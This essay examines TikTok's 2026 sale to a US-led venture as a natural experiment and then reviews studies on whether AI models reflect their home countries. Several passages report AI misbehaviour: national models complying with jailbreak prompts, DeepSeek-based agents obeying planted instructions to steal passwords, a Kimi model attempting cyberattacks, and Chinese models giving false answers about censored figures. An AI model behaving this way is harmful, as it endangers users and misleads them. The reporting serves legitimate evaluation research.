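Comparisons between domestic and foreign firms usually can't show whether nationality explains their differences, because the firms also differ in other ways. TikTok's change of owner comes close to isolating the effect of nationality. On 22 January 2026, majority control of the video app's American business passed from ByteDance, a Chinese company, to a joint venture led mainly by American investors. Its 200 million American users kept the same app, though TikTok asked them to accept new terms, according to AFP's *TikTok in the US goes American, but questions remain* (2026).

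Social scientists would call TikTok's change of owner a natural experiment. In a natural experiment, something outside the researchers' control alters one feature and leaves most others alone, so any difference afterwards probably comes from that feature. This one is flawed because no group of American users stayed with ByteDance to serve as a comparison, and a technical failure hit the app three days after the sale. ByteDance had also spent years under threat of a ban, which gave it a strong reason to behave well, so the period just before the sale may make Chinese control look better than it would have been without that threat.

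### What ByteDance sold and what it kept

In 2024 Congress ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or see the app banned. Lawmakers feared that the Chinese government could use it to collect Americans' data or to influence what they watched. President Trump repeatedly delayed the ban while his administration negotiated a deal.

The American cloud computing company Oracle, the American private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX each hold 15 per cent of the joint venture. Affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors hold nearly a third, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), and smaller investors hold the rest. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, just under the 20 per cent at which the law would treat the venture as foreign-controlled. It is still the largest single shareholder, as Trivium China (2026) pointed out.

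The layers of control changed hands unevenly.

| Layer | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Majority ownership | ByteDance | The joint venture's other investors |
| Storage of American users' data | Oracle, since 2022 | Oracle |
| Content moderation | TikTok, under ByteDance | The joint venture |
| Recommendation algorithm | ByteDance | ByteDance owns it; the venture licenses it and promises to retrain it |
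| Advertising and shopping | ByteDance | ByteDance |

The algorithm matters most to users, because it picks the videos in each person's "For You" feed. TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, told staff in December 2025 that ByteDance would keep the intellectual property and license it to the venture for a fee. Chew still runs TikTok in the rest of the world and sits on the venture's board. Some American employees still work for a company ByteDance owns, according to Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok splits US workforce as ByteDance retains control of key operations (report)*.

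The 2024 law forbids the new owners from cooperating with ByteDance on the algorithm, and critics with very different politics think the licence violates this ban. They include the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours a hard line on China (FDD (2026)), and Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat who had opposed the law. In a letter to the venture's president, Markey (2026) asked whether ByteDance had handed over a copy of the code once and for all or would keep monitoring and overseeing it.

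The venture has promised to inspect the code for Chinese manipulation. But TikTok runs on an estimated two billion lines of code, and Oracle told the Justice Department that a review would take three years. Markey also imagined ByteDance hiding a malicious change in an urgent security fix. The venture would then have to choose between installing the fix without reviewing it and leaving its users exposed during the review.

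Much of this resembles Project Texas, a plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier to satisfy American officials. ByteDance offered to store Americans' data in the United States, set up an independent board and let officials examine the code. Fortune (2026) concluded that the main difference in the final deal was ownership. This helps the natural experiment, because the effect of the owner's nationality would be harder to isolate if the sale had also brought in entirely new safeguards.

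### The record under ByteDance

In the best-documented abuse under ByteDance, employees looked up the data of several reporters who covered the company, hoping to find out who was leaking to them. They compared the reporters' IP addresses with those of ByteDance staff to see whether the two groups had been in the same places. ByteDance admitted this in December 2022 and fired four employees, two in China and two in the United States. Engineers in China also had access to American users' data, according to Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga*.

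This was a serious misuse of personal data, and it justified some of Congress's fears. But the employees seem to have been protecting their company, not carrying out orders from Beijing. American companies have done similar things. In 2014, for example, Uber investigated one of its managers for tracking a reporter's trips without her permission.

The evidence that ByteDance manipulated what Americans watched is weaker. A widely cited 2023 report by the Network Contagion Research Institute compared the number of posts under 60 hashtags on TikTok and Instagram, and concluded from the differences that TikTok was probably suppressing some topics. The comparison didn't account for differences in the apps' age, audience or availability around the world.

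Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues ran a much better test during the 2024 election and published it in *Nature* in 2026. They created hundreds of fake accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia, trained each one by showing it Democratic or Republican videos, and recorded what TikTok recommended next. Their January 2025 draft reported that the Republican accounts received about 11.8 per cent more videos that matched their politics than the Democratic accounts did, and that the Democratic accounts received about 7.5 per cent more videos from the other side. Differences in likes, views and followers didn't explain the gap.

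The skew was real, but nothing in the study shows that anyone at ByteDance intended it, let alone the Chinese government. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues (2022) had found something similar at an American company, Twitter, whose algorithm amplified right-leaning politics in six of the seven countries they studied. They had stronger evidence than outsiders can get from TikTok, because Twitter had randomly assigned some users to a feed without the algorithm.

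### The week after the sale

Within days of the sale, users accused TikTok's new owners of blocking or hiding videos about immigration raids, Jeffrey Epstein and Alex Pretti, a protester whose shooting in Minneapolis had caused outrage. The suspicion was plausible because Oracle's founder, Larry Ellison, is a close ally of President Trump. California's governor called for an investigation.

Eight academics, led by researchers at New York University's Center for Social Media, AI, and Politics, checked these claims in Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026). They counted public posts from 1 to 29 January that contained particular keywords, and added up the views. Some keywords were about immigration enforcement ("ICE", "Alex Pretti" and "Renee Good", a woman whom an immigration agent had killed). Others were about politics more generally ("Trump" and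 "Epstein") or unrelated to politics ("recipe" and "Oscar"). The data covered more than 100,000 videos, according to NHPR's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026).

Posts on every topic, including recipes, fell almost to zero on 25 January. Posts with the immigration keywords recovered about a day later, and views also began to rebound. If the new owners had been suppressing politics, political posts should have fallen while recipe posts continued as normal. The pattern fits TikTok's explanation that a data centre had failed. A winter storm was causing power cuts across the eastern United States at the time, and Oracle has three data centres in Virginia, in the storm's path.

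The study is good evidence against the most dramatic accusation, that TikTok had stopped showing political videos. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the new owners, because it covers only their first week. TikTok also told NPR that it hadn't changed the algorithm since the sale. If so, the researchers were comparing the same algorithm under two owners, and we wouldn't expect them to find much difference.

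### How pooled data produced a false gap

A later study, *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026), looked for subtler suppression. Two researchers at New York University Abu Dhabi followed 67 political accounts from 3 to 28 April. They chose accounts on both sides of three issues: immigration enforcement, Trump, and Israel and Palestine. Every hour they recorded the views, likes, comments, shares and saves on each account's recent videos, collecting 556,946 observations of 2,753 videos. They measured reach as views per thousand followers.

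They first pooled all the hourly observations and compared the two sides, as many earlier studies had done. TikTok seemed to be hiding critics of Trump and supporters of the Palestinians. Under the test they used, the odds of getting such a gap by chance were less than one in 10¹⁴⁰, which would normally be considered conclusive.

But the observations weren't independent. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Danes are taller than Swedes, and measures five of each every hour for 100 hours. That gives her 1,000 measurements of only ten people. If one of the Danes is very tall, his height appears 100 times, and a test that treats every measurement as a different person will show a national difference with high confidence. A video's view count also barely changes from one hour to the next. Ibrahim and Girmay calculated that 173,050 hourly observations of videos about the three issues, all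 from 59 accounts, held only as much information as about 960 independent ones.

They then checked how often the pooled method would find a gap that didn't exist. They randomly assigned the accounts to sides 3,000 times, which removed any real link between an account's politics and its reach. The pooled test still found a significant gap 95 per cent of the time. A test that counted each account once did so about 4 per cent of the time, close to the expected 5 per cent.

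The two sides also differed in ways unrelated to their opinions. The typical pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the typical pro-Israeli one. Views grow more slowly than followers, so large accounts get fewer views per follower even if TikTok treats all accounts alike. The pro-Palestinian accounts also posted mostly in Arabic.

When each account was counted once, the gap in reach disappeared. The results imply that a randomly chosen pro-Trump account has greater reach than a randomly chosen anti-Trump account about 54 per cent of the time, which is little better than a coin toss. The figure for pro-Israeli accounts compared with pro-Palestinian ones is about 53 per cent. The researchers had too few accounts to draw any conclusion about immigration enforcement.

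Ibrahim and Girmay report no evidence of moderate or large suppression. But the Trump comparison included only 31 accounts, so the uncertainty is large. The data are compatible with pro-Trump accounts winning nearly three in four of those random pairings, which most critics of Trump would consider a large advantage.

The one clear difference the researchers found was that viewers were more likely to like, share and save videos from anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian accounts. They think this is because these accounts have keener audiences. That is the most likely explanation, but if the algorithm rewards videos that people like and share, we might have expected those accounts to reach more people than they did.

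### What outsiders can't see

Some users said TikTok had blocked the word "Epstein" in private messages, which neither team could read. The teams also could not see which videos the app recommended to any particular person. TikTok could have removed a small number of posts, or hidden anti-Trump videos while promoting pro-Trump ones with the same keywords, without changing the January totals much.

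The April study has no data from before the sale, so it can't show whether the new owners changed anything. Its view counts are also worldwide totals. If the American version of the algorithm showed a video to fewer people while the video stayed popular in Canada and Britain, the total would understate the drop in American views.

Benjamin Guinaudeau, who led the January study, told NPR that TikTok can say "just about anything" about changes to its algorithm because nobody can verify it. His team also warned against false accusations, because if users will accuse a company of favouring the president whatever it does, the company has less to lose by actually favouring him.

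### The new privacy terms

The privacy policy that took effect with the sale caused a second wave of alarm because it listed immigration status among the sensitive information TikTok might process. Some users feared that the new owners would pass this information to immigration agents. But the clause was already in the 2024 policy, which ByteDance had written. California law requires companies to disclose the kinds of sensitive information they handle, including anything that users reveal in their own videos.

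Other changes were new. In the old policy, TikTok said that the app didn't collect precise satellite location from American users, while the new one allows it with the user's permission. *Decoding the Legalese* (2026) used a language model to extract and score the promises in thousands of organisations' privacy policies, including both of TikTok's. TikTok's scores for transparency and user protection both fell after the sale, mainly because the 2026 policy left out a limit on access to users' data. In 2024 TikTok had said that other companies in its corporate group could get remote access to the data only "as needed".

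Congress had forced the sale largely to limit who could reach Americans' data, but TikTok promised less on this point in its first privacy policy under American control than in its last one under Chinese control. A policy only describes what a company allows itself to do, however, and "as needed" was always a weak restriction.

### The August settlement

In August 2024 the Justice Department sued TikTok and ByteDance for collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent and ignoring parents who asked them to delete accounts. The companies were already under a 2019 court order, known as a consent decree, over similar conduct by Musical.ly, an app ByteDance had merged into TikTok. The decree let federal officials demand records and reports to check that the companies were obeying the law.

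TikTok and the Justice Department settled on 21 August 2026 for $400 million, one of the largest settlements ever under the children's privacy law. Business Standard's *TikTok reaches $400 mn settlement with US DOJ over children's privacy* (2026) reports that TikTok would pay $300 million at once and $100 million after a court cancelled the 2019 decree. Raw Story's *Insiders blow lid off 'sweetheart' deal TikTok reached with Trump DOJ* (2026) criticised the settlement for ending a federal monitoring requirement. The children's privacy law still applies to TikTok, but without the decree, officials lose a way to catch violations early and a court order they could enforce quickly.

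In justifying the settlement, the Justice Department said that changes in TikTok's ownership, management and privacy practices had "materially advanced the public interests" behind the lawsuit, according to Yicai Global's *TikTok Settles Children's Privacy Case With US for USD400 Million* (2026). Some of those changes were directly relevant, including better age controls and more parental oversight, but the change of owner was not, since an American company can also profit from children's data. In 2022 the American game company Epic Games agreed to pay $275 million for breaking the same law.

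The government also let federal employees use TikTok on their work devices again. In July the Justice Department decided that the ban no longer covered the app, and on 11 August the White House budget office withdrew its instructions for enforcing the ban, according to China Money Network's *TikTok Ban Lifted on US Government Devices Amid Ownership Shift* (2026). Mike Masnick (2026) of the technology blog Techdirt argues that the law's plain wording still bans TikTok. The app's code still came from ByteDance, and Markey had asked in May whether anyone had finished checking it.

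### Whose risks changed

The sale was probably an improvement for a Uyghur activist in Virginia. A majority-American board now oversees her data and decides which videos break the rules, so Chinese officials have fewer ways to obtain her data or influence those decisions. They may still have some, because ByteDance runs the shopping and advertising businesses, which are hard to operate without customer data.

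The change of owner gives someone in Minneapolis who posts videos of immigration raids a new reason to worry about censorship. The Chinese government had little interest in silencing her, but her own government might, and it now has more influence over the people who run the app. Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown University, told NPR that the 2024 law in effect let the president choose TikTok's new owners. The investors are also reportedly paying the government a multibillion-dollar fee, according to Canadian Lawyer's *TikTok launches joint venture to maintain US operations*. Neither study found that the owners had used their position against users like her.

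For most users, who are neither activists nor exiles, the app is the same, its algorithm comes from the same company, and their data is still on Oracle's servers. American courts and Congress can reach the new owners more easily, which could matter a great deal if something goes wrong. So far, though, the government has used the owners' change of nationality mainly as a reason to check less.

Germany and Austria now want European owners for TikTok's EU business, citing the Chinese state's access to data (Constantin, 2026, *Germany, Austria want TikTok under EU ownership*). TikTok says the plan has no merit. EU law already requires the largest platforms to give approved researchers access to their data, a protection that the American sale didn't provide. The European Commission said in October 2025 that TikTok was probably breaking its duty to share public data with researchers, and it can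 fine the company without a change of owner.

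## Tests of whether AI models reflect the people of their home country

A language model is easier to test than TikTok's feed, because anyone can ask a Chinese, a French and an American model the same question and compare the answers. Researchers have done this to check a common argument for sovereign AI, that a model built at home will answer questions about the country more accurately and better reflect its people's values. Developers replace their models every few months, so most of the models tested are already out of date.

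### Knowledge of the home country

*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, all now superseded, in English, French, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Norwegian. The researchers collected 100 to 227 multiple-choice questions for each language on subjects such as history, customs and geography, many from citizenship tests and from school or civil service exams. One Korean question asked which of four festivals was not a main holiday of the Joseon dynasty.

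The home model didn't reliably score highest. On the Korean questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 87.6 per cent and HyperClovaX, from the Korean company Naver, scored 71.7 per cent. On the Chinese questions, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B scored 85.3 per cent and GPT-4o scored 81.7 per cent. In French, GPT-4o scored 98.1 per cent and the largest French model scored 95.2 per cent. HyperClovaX outscored the large French and Chinese models by at least 14 points in Korean, so Naver's work on Korean text evidently helped, but not enough to make up for GPT-4o's other advantages.

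Larger models generally contain more knowledge, whichever country they come from. Six of the ten models were small, with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers a developer adjusts in training) or fewer. Comparing only those six is a fairer test of whether a model's origin matters.

| Language | Small home model | Score | Best small foreign model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Llama3-8B (US) | 97.0% | Qwen2-7B (China) | 95.0% |
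| Chinese | Qwen2-7B (China) | 85.3% | Ministral-8B (France) | 55.1% |
| Korean | Exaone3-7.8B (Korea) | 44.8% | Qwen2-7B (China) | 42.8% |
| French | Ministral-8B (France) | 86.7% | Qwen2-7B (China) | 89.5% |
| Thai | Typhoon-Llama3-8B (Thailand) | 45.8% | Qwen2-7B (China) | 47.6% |

The home model leads in English, Chinese and Korean but not in French or Thai. Outside Chinese, the gaps are only about two to four questions, too small to separate the models with any confidence. The Chinese lead is very large, but it may have more to do with the test than with China. The Chinese questions came from C-Eval, a public benchmark that Alibaba uses to promote its models, so Alibaba may have prepared them for such questions. The small and large Qwen models got the same score in Chinese, although the large one did better in every other language.

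The Thai result should worry small countries. The Thai company SCBX made Typhoon by training Meta's Llama 3 further on Thai text. Typhoon still scored slightly lower on the Thai questions than the original Llama 3, which got 47.1 per cent. A Swedish model for the Nordic languages, also built on Llama 3, scored slightly lower than the original on the Norwegian questions, though Norway isn't its home country.

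Chae and colleagues also asked 15 native speakers, an average of two or three per language, to rate the models' writing without knowing which model wrote it. When the models answered questions about everyday Korean customs, the raters gave GPT-4o 4.8 out of 5 for cultural fit and HyperClovaX 4.3. When the models continued a passage from a Korean novel, HyperClovaX got 4.7 and GPT-4o 4.3. There were too few raters to settle which model is better, but exam questions may well miss some of what a local model does best.

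Some of the national models were much less safe. The team took ten harmful requests, on subjects such as crime and self-harm, and put each one into 75 prompts designed to trick a model into complying. Llama 3 complied 15.6 per cent of the time. Models from smaller companies with mainly domestic customers complied between 32.2 and 73.6 per cent of the time, and the Thai and Swedish models did so two to three times as often as the Llama 3 model they were built from. Extra training can unintentionally make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Any company could make this mistake, but a government that checks its national model only for fluency wouldn't notice it.

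### The values of Chinese and American people

A model can describe a country's holidays correctly but answer questions about values differently from its people. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models two surveys that people in both countries had already answered. In the first, 517 Chinese and 515 American people rated how well 36 moral statements described them. One statement was about teaching children to be loyal to their country. In the second, part of the World Values Survey, 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American people rated how justifiable 19 actions were, such as divorce, euthanasia and corporal punishment.

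The researchers asked each model every question 20 times and averaged the answers. They then compared priorities, ignoring whether a person or model tended to give high marks.

| Respondent (invented) | Preventing harm | Loyalty | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Chinese | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Model | 5 | 3 | 1 |

All three averages are 3. Subtracting 3 from each rating leaves (2, −1, −1) for the American, (0, 1, −1) for the Chinese respondent and (2, 0, −2) for the model. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two of these lists, which is 1 if the priorities match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The score is 6 ÷ (√6 × √8), or 0.87, for the model and the American, and 2 ÷ (√2 × √8), or 0.5, for the model and the Chinese respondent. The model is closer to the American mainly because preventing harm is the top priority for both.

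Haslett and colleagues found that all 20 models gave answers closer to those of Americans than to those of Chinese people, although a few refused some of the World Values Survey questions, so part of that comparison excludes them. On that survey, the models' similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people, and the gap was only about 0.03 smaller for Chinese models. On the moral statements, a model's origin made no detectable difference. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, moved its answers only slightly towards those of Chinese people.

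A few topics accounted for most of the gap. Americans and the models gave their highest ratings to statements about caring for others and preventing harm, while the Chinese participants gave these average ratings. Like the Americans, the models were also more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex, and less accepting of corporal punishment, than the Chinese participants were. The Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than the American models did.

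Developers keep their training data secret, so the researchers could only suggest explanations. About half the text on the web is in English, and Chinese companies need as much text as they can get. Some may also have trained their models on the output of American ones, as OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing. Developers in both countries also tune their models to be helpful and harmless, which would raise the ratings for preventing harm.

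"Chinese values" are also an imprecise standard for judging a model. On the moral statements, the average Chinese answer was slightly closer to the answers of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people, though the models leaned towards Americans far more strongly. The World Values Survey has no answers from China to its questions about political regimes, where a Chinese model might be most distinctive.

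### Votes at the United Nations

On foreign policy, models can differ sharply from their home country's government. In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) gave four models the full text of 5,555 resolutions that the UN General Assembly adopted by divided vote between 1946 and 2025. Each model had to support, oppose or abstain based only on the content, without representing any country. GPT-5 supported 97.3 per cent of the resolutions, Google's Gemini 88.5 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 77.8 per cent. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, supported only 37.8 per cent, while China supported 84.8 per cent of those it voted on.

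Counting matching votes can mislead, because a model that supports nearly every resolution will agree with any country that does the same. Chupilkin therefore also used a method that political scientists developed for governments. It places all the countries and models along a single line, with those that vote alike close together. It gives more weight to the resolutions that best separate opposing camps, because a nearly unanimous yes vote reveals little about where any country belongs on the line.

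For 2001 to 2025, all four models were farther from the United States on this line than from any other permanent member of the Security Council. GPT-5, Claude and Gemini were closest to Russia, and DeepSeek was closest to France. By the simple count, the three American models agreed most with China, while the Chinese-made DeepSeek agreed with China least.

GPT-5 hasn't necessarily adopted Russian opinions. The General Assembly passes many resolutions that attach appealing principles to disputed details, and a model that responds to the principle will usually support the resolution. In 2020, for example, 187 countries voted for a resolution on the right to food, which also made demands about trade and technology transfer. The United States was one of two that voted against it, and all four models supported it. Placing countries and models on a single line also hides disagreements on particular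 issues, since a model could sit near Russia overall and still disagree with it about Ukraine. Chupilkin used one English prompt and took one answer per resolution, so different wording might have changed the models' positions.

For citizens, the bigger problem is that a government's vote can differ from public opinion. Suppose 70 per cent of Americans favour a resolution that their government opposes for legal reasons. A model that supports it disagrees with the government but agrees with most Americans. The UN results are good evidence that a model doesn't inherit its home government's foreign policy, but they can't show whether it agrees with the public, because nobody polled the public on the 5,555 resolutions.

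### Which politicians a model praises

*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict all this. In late 2024 the researchers asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, without asking for an opinion. In a new conversation, they showed each model its own description and asked how favourable the description was. This is a more realistic test than most, because people ask chatbots who somebody is far more often than they give them a moral questionnaire.

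Western models tended to be more favourable than models from Arab countries to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. American models answering in English were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese, which were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. This second comparison changes the language as well as the country, so it may overstate the effect of the country alone.

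Models from the same country also differed by company. Among American models, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to people who supported progressive causes, while Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, favoured people who supported national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were more like Grok than Gemini. In China, Baidu's model was more favourable to central planning, and Alibaba's was more favourable to the United States and Europe, perhaps because Alibaba wants foreign customers.

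### What Chinese models refuse to discuss

Models from different countries differ most clearly in how often they refuse to answer. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, in 100 separate conversations each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. None of the American models refused more than 3 per cent.

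These rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see, because most of the questions were about people and events that China was known to censor. But censorship can also affect questions that seem harmless. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because inscriptions near it praise Mao Zedong.

The models sometimes gave a false answer instead of refusing. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who died in Chinese custody, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. This is worse for the user than a refusal, which at least shows that something is missing. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models, though two of the Chinese models did no worse than the American ones.

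Chinese law is the obvious explanation. Since August 2023, companies that offer AI to the public have had to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that harms the nation's image. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before release, and the internet regulator audits how models handle political questions. In a 2025 campaign, the regulator had several companies strengthen their filters.

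Pan and Xu checked whether the Chinese models refused more questions because they were less capable or had learned from different text. In either case, they should also have refused harmless questions more often, but the gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. The Chinese models also refused many of the same questions in English, so Chinese-language training text can't be the whole cause. ChatGLM refused least and was the only one of the four released before the 2023 rules, but its academic origins might explain its openness just as well. The researchers say they haven't proved that the rules caused the censorship, but no other explanation fits the pattern nearly as well.

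This is strong evidence against the assumption that domestic AI serves citizens. A student in Shanghai would learn more about Liu Xiaobo from an American model than from a Chinese one, but her government blocks ChatGPT.

### The US government's tests

American officials have reported similar results. In 2025 tests, NIST found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did, but the rates were fairly low. On one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

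NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* used a larger set of questions and reported that the model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched about 26 per cent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The model therefore served foreigners better than it served Chinese people asking in their own language.

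NIST is not neutral. It is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary used the DeepSeek results to declare that "American AI dominates". Its test also checked only for Chinese official narratives, so an American model could have repeated the US government's narratives without lowering its score. Congress has an interest as well. *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, accuses DeepSeek's model of covertly censoring information in line with Chinese law and calls the company a profound threat to national security.

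There are still good reasons to believe the finding about censorship. Pan and Xu, who work at American universities rather than for the government, found the same thing with different questions. NIST has also published results unfavorable to American companies. Its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, put that model about eight months behind the best American ones but found it cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. That evaluation covered ability and cost and gave no result for censorship.

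The safety results are harder to dismiss as politics, because a model either helps with a malicious request or doesn't. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of malicious requests that used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Software agents running on it were 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to obey planted instructions, such as to steal a user's passwords. In 2026 British and American government testers found that the safeguards of a newer Moonshot model, Kimi K3, didn't stop it from attempting to develop cyberattacks, NIST reported.

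An American is safer with a domestic model, but a Thai or Chinese user may be safer with a foreign one. The most likely reason is that some developers put more effort into safeguards than others.

### Chinese and Western models on Swiss questions

If models reflect their creators, Chinese and Western models should disagree about politics in general as well as about China. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) tested this with 67 questions from Smartvote, a Swiss website that helps voters choose candidates. The questions cover policies such as a national minimum wage. Barmettler used the answers of 184 members of parliament to draw a map on which politicians with similar answers appear close together, then added 66 models from the United States, China, France, Canada and Israel.

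All 66 models fell in one small area to the left of the Swiss parliament's centre, and a model's country of origin didn't predict its position. The leading models from 19 families agreed with one another more than members of the same Swiss party did. A Swiss voter who consulted a Chinese, a French and an American chatbot would mostly have got the same opinions from all three.

Barmettler also had eight leading models vote on 48 Swiss referendums after reading a short official summary of each. On these concrete proposals, most models sided with centrist parties more than with the left. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 picked the winning side in 47 of the 48 votes, while Grok, which voted yes only three times, picked it in 29.

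GPT-5.4's result is remarkable for a foreign model, but its training data may have included the outcomes. Barmettler looked for a drop in accuracy on referendums held after a model's release and found no significant drop, though there were very few such votes. No Swiss model was tested, so we can't tell whether one would have done better. The Smartvote questions were asked only in German, and the Chinese models' answers might have differed more from the others' if the questions had been in Chinese.

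### Where the differences come from

Developers shape a model's answers in stages. They first train it to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, which produces a base model. They then tune the base model with examples and ratings of good answers until it behaves like an assistant, and they may add written instructions or filters before release. A government can influence each stage. For example, decades of Chinese censorship have removed accounts of many protests from the text available to train models, and China's current rules also govern the tuning and the filters.

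Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tried to separate the effects of training text and later tuning. They compared the base and tuned versions of small models from seven developers. They gave both versions short accounts of disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked which side had acted more justifiably. They then swapped the countries' names, so that a model with no national preference would favor each country equally often.

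Tuning moved Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 from close to neutral about China to favouring it at odds of about 18 to 1. For six of the seven developers, tuning moved the model towards the home side, which for the American and French developers meant away from China. But with only seven developers, a split at least that lopsided would happen by chance one time in eight if each direction were equally likely. The other Chinese models ended up near neutral or slightly against China. The Qwen result is convincing evidence that tuning can create a national bias, but the study can't show that it usually does.

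Qwen 2.5 also shows that a model's country of origin is a poor guide to its answers. The same company made these versions under the same laws, but the small one sided with China in international disputes, while a larger one gave moral answers closer to those of Americans. Buyl and colleagues also found it more favorable to the West than Baidu's model.

The language of the question matters too, sometimes more than the model. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, had 11 models from five countries write about 14 subjects, including immigration, gender and climate change, in 16 languages. Each model wrote passages supporting each side and passages meant to be neutral. The researchers measured where the neutral passages fell between the two sides. Language accounted for about five times as much of the systematic variation in that position as the choice of model did.

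A Greek speaker who switches to English may therefore notice a bigger change than one who switches from an American to a Chinese model. But the systematic variation was only 12 per cent of the total. Most of the rest came from how the researchers worded each request, so one answer is weak evidence of a model's politics in any language.

Pan and Xu found the opposite, that the model's country mattered more than the language. The results probably differ because the studies asked about different topics. Amayuelas and colleagues asked about issues that models from every country will discuss, and counted only 790 refusals in about 74,000 responses. Pan and Xu asked about dissidents and protests, which Chinese companies have a legal reason to avoid.

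In *We're Cooked!*, Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026) also found that the user's language can matter more than the developer's nationality. They asked eight models to translate a recipe into the language of "the enemy", without saying who the enemy was. All eight chose Russian when the request was in Ukrainian and Arabic when it was in Hebrew. None chose its own developer's language. The four Chinese models behaved alike, but GPT-5's choices were closer to theirs than to those of the other American models. The study was exploratory, and a model's choice of language doesn't necessarily show that it supports a side.

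Sorted by subject, the results fit together fairly well.

| Subject | Difference between Chinese and Western models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Dissidents, protests and other censored topics | Very large | Pan and Xu |
| Political figures | Clear, especially for Chinese activists and communist leaders | Buyl and colleagues |
| Disputes between countries | Large for Qwen, small or uncertain for the others | Bladon and Bent |
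| UN resolutions | DeepSeek stands apart, but not on China's side | Chupilkin |
| Family, sex and harm | Very small | Haslett and colleagues |
| Swiss policy | None detected | Barmettler |

A model's nationality shows most on topics that its home government polices. The Chinese government punishes companies whose chatbots discuss Liu Xiaobo freely, so companies make sure their models don't. It has much less reason to care how a model answers questions about divorce or the Swiss minimum wage, and on those topics the answers reflect the training text and tuning methods that developers everywhere share. DeepSeek's UN votes suggest that even foreign policy questions may escape the government's attention if they touch no known taboo.

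Almost all the evidence for this pattern comes from China, because few researchers have tested models from other countries with strict censorship. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a Thai model, for example, should differ most from foreign models on the monarchy and hardly at all on food.

### Political pressure and an owner's opinions in the United States

American developers face political pressure as well. In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it treats diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma to keep out. Defense Secretary Hegseth's "any lawful use" memo of January 2026 also ruled out models with ideological "tuning". In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general demanded records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta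 because several chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism.

Supporters of the order can point to many studies that found models lean left on questionnaires, as all 66 did in Switzerland, and a government can reasonably refuse to pay for a slanted product. But somebody has to decide what counts as neutral, and Buyl and colleagues warn that this leaves neutrality rules open to political abuse. They would rather governments kept a few companies from dominating the market and made developers disclose their choices. The order does little to ease their worry, because it calls one side's ideas dogma.

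American pressure is still much weaker than China's. A company that ignores the order loses federal customers but can sell the same model to everyone else, and it can take the government to court. A Chinese company that ignores the rules can't legally offer its chatbot to the public. But the order could affect ordinary Americans, because maintaining a separate model for the government is expensive. None of the studies here was designed to measure whether the order has changed any model's answers.

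A model's owner can influence it without any law. In July 2025, days after Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4, the programmer Simon Willison asked it to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject, then answered "Israel". Other users saw it do the same on other controversial questions.

Willison found no written instruction for Grok to consult Musk, and he doubted that anyone had intended it to do so. xAI explained that the model had no opinion of its own but could identify xAI as its maker, so it looked up what the company or Musk might have said. The company then changed the instructions to tell Grok not to rely on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

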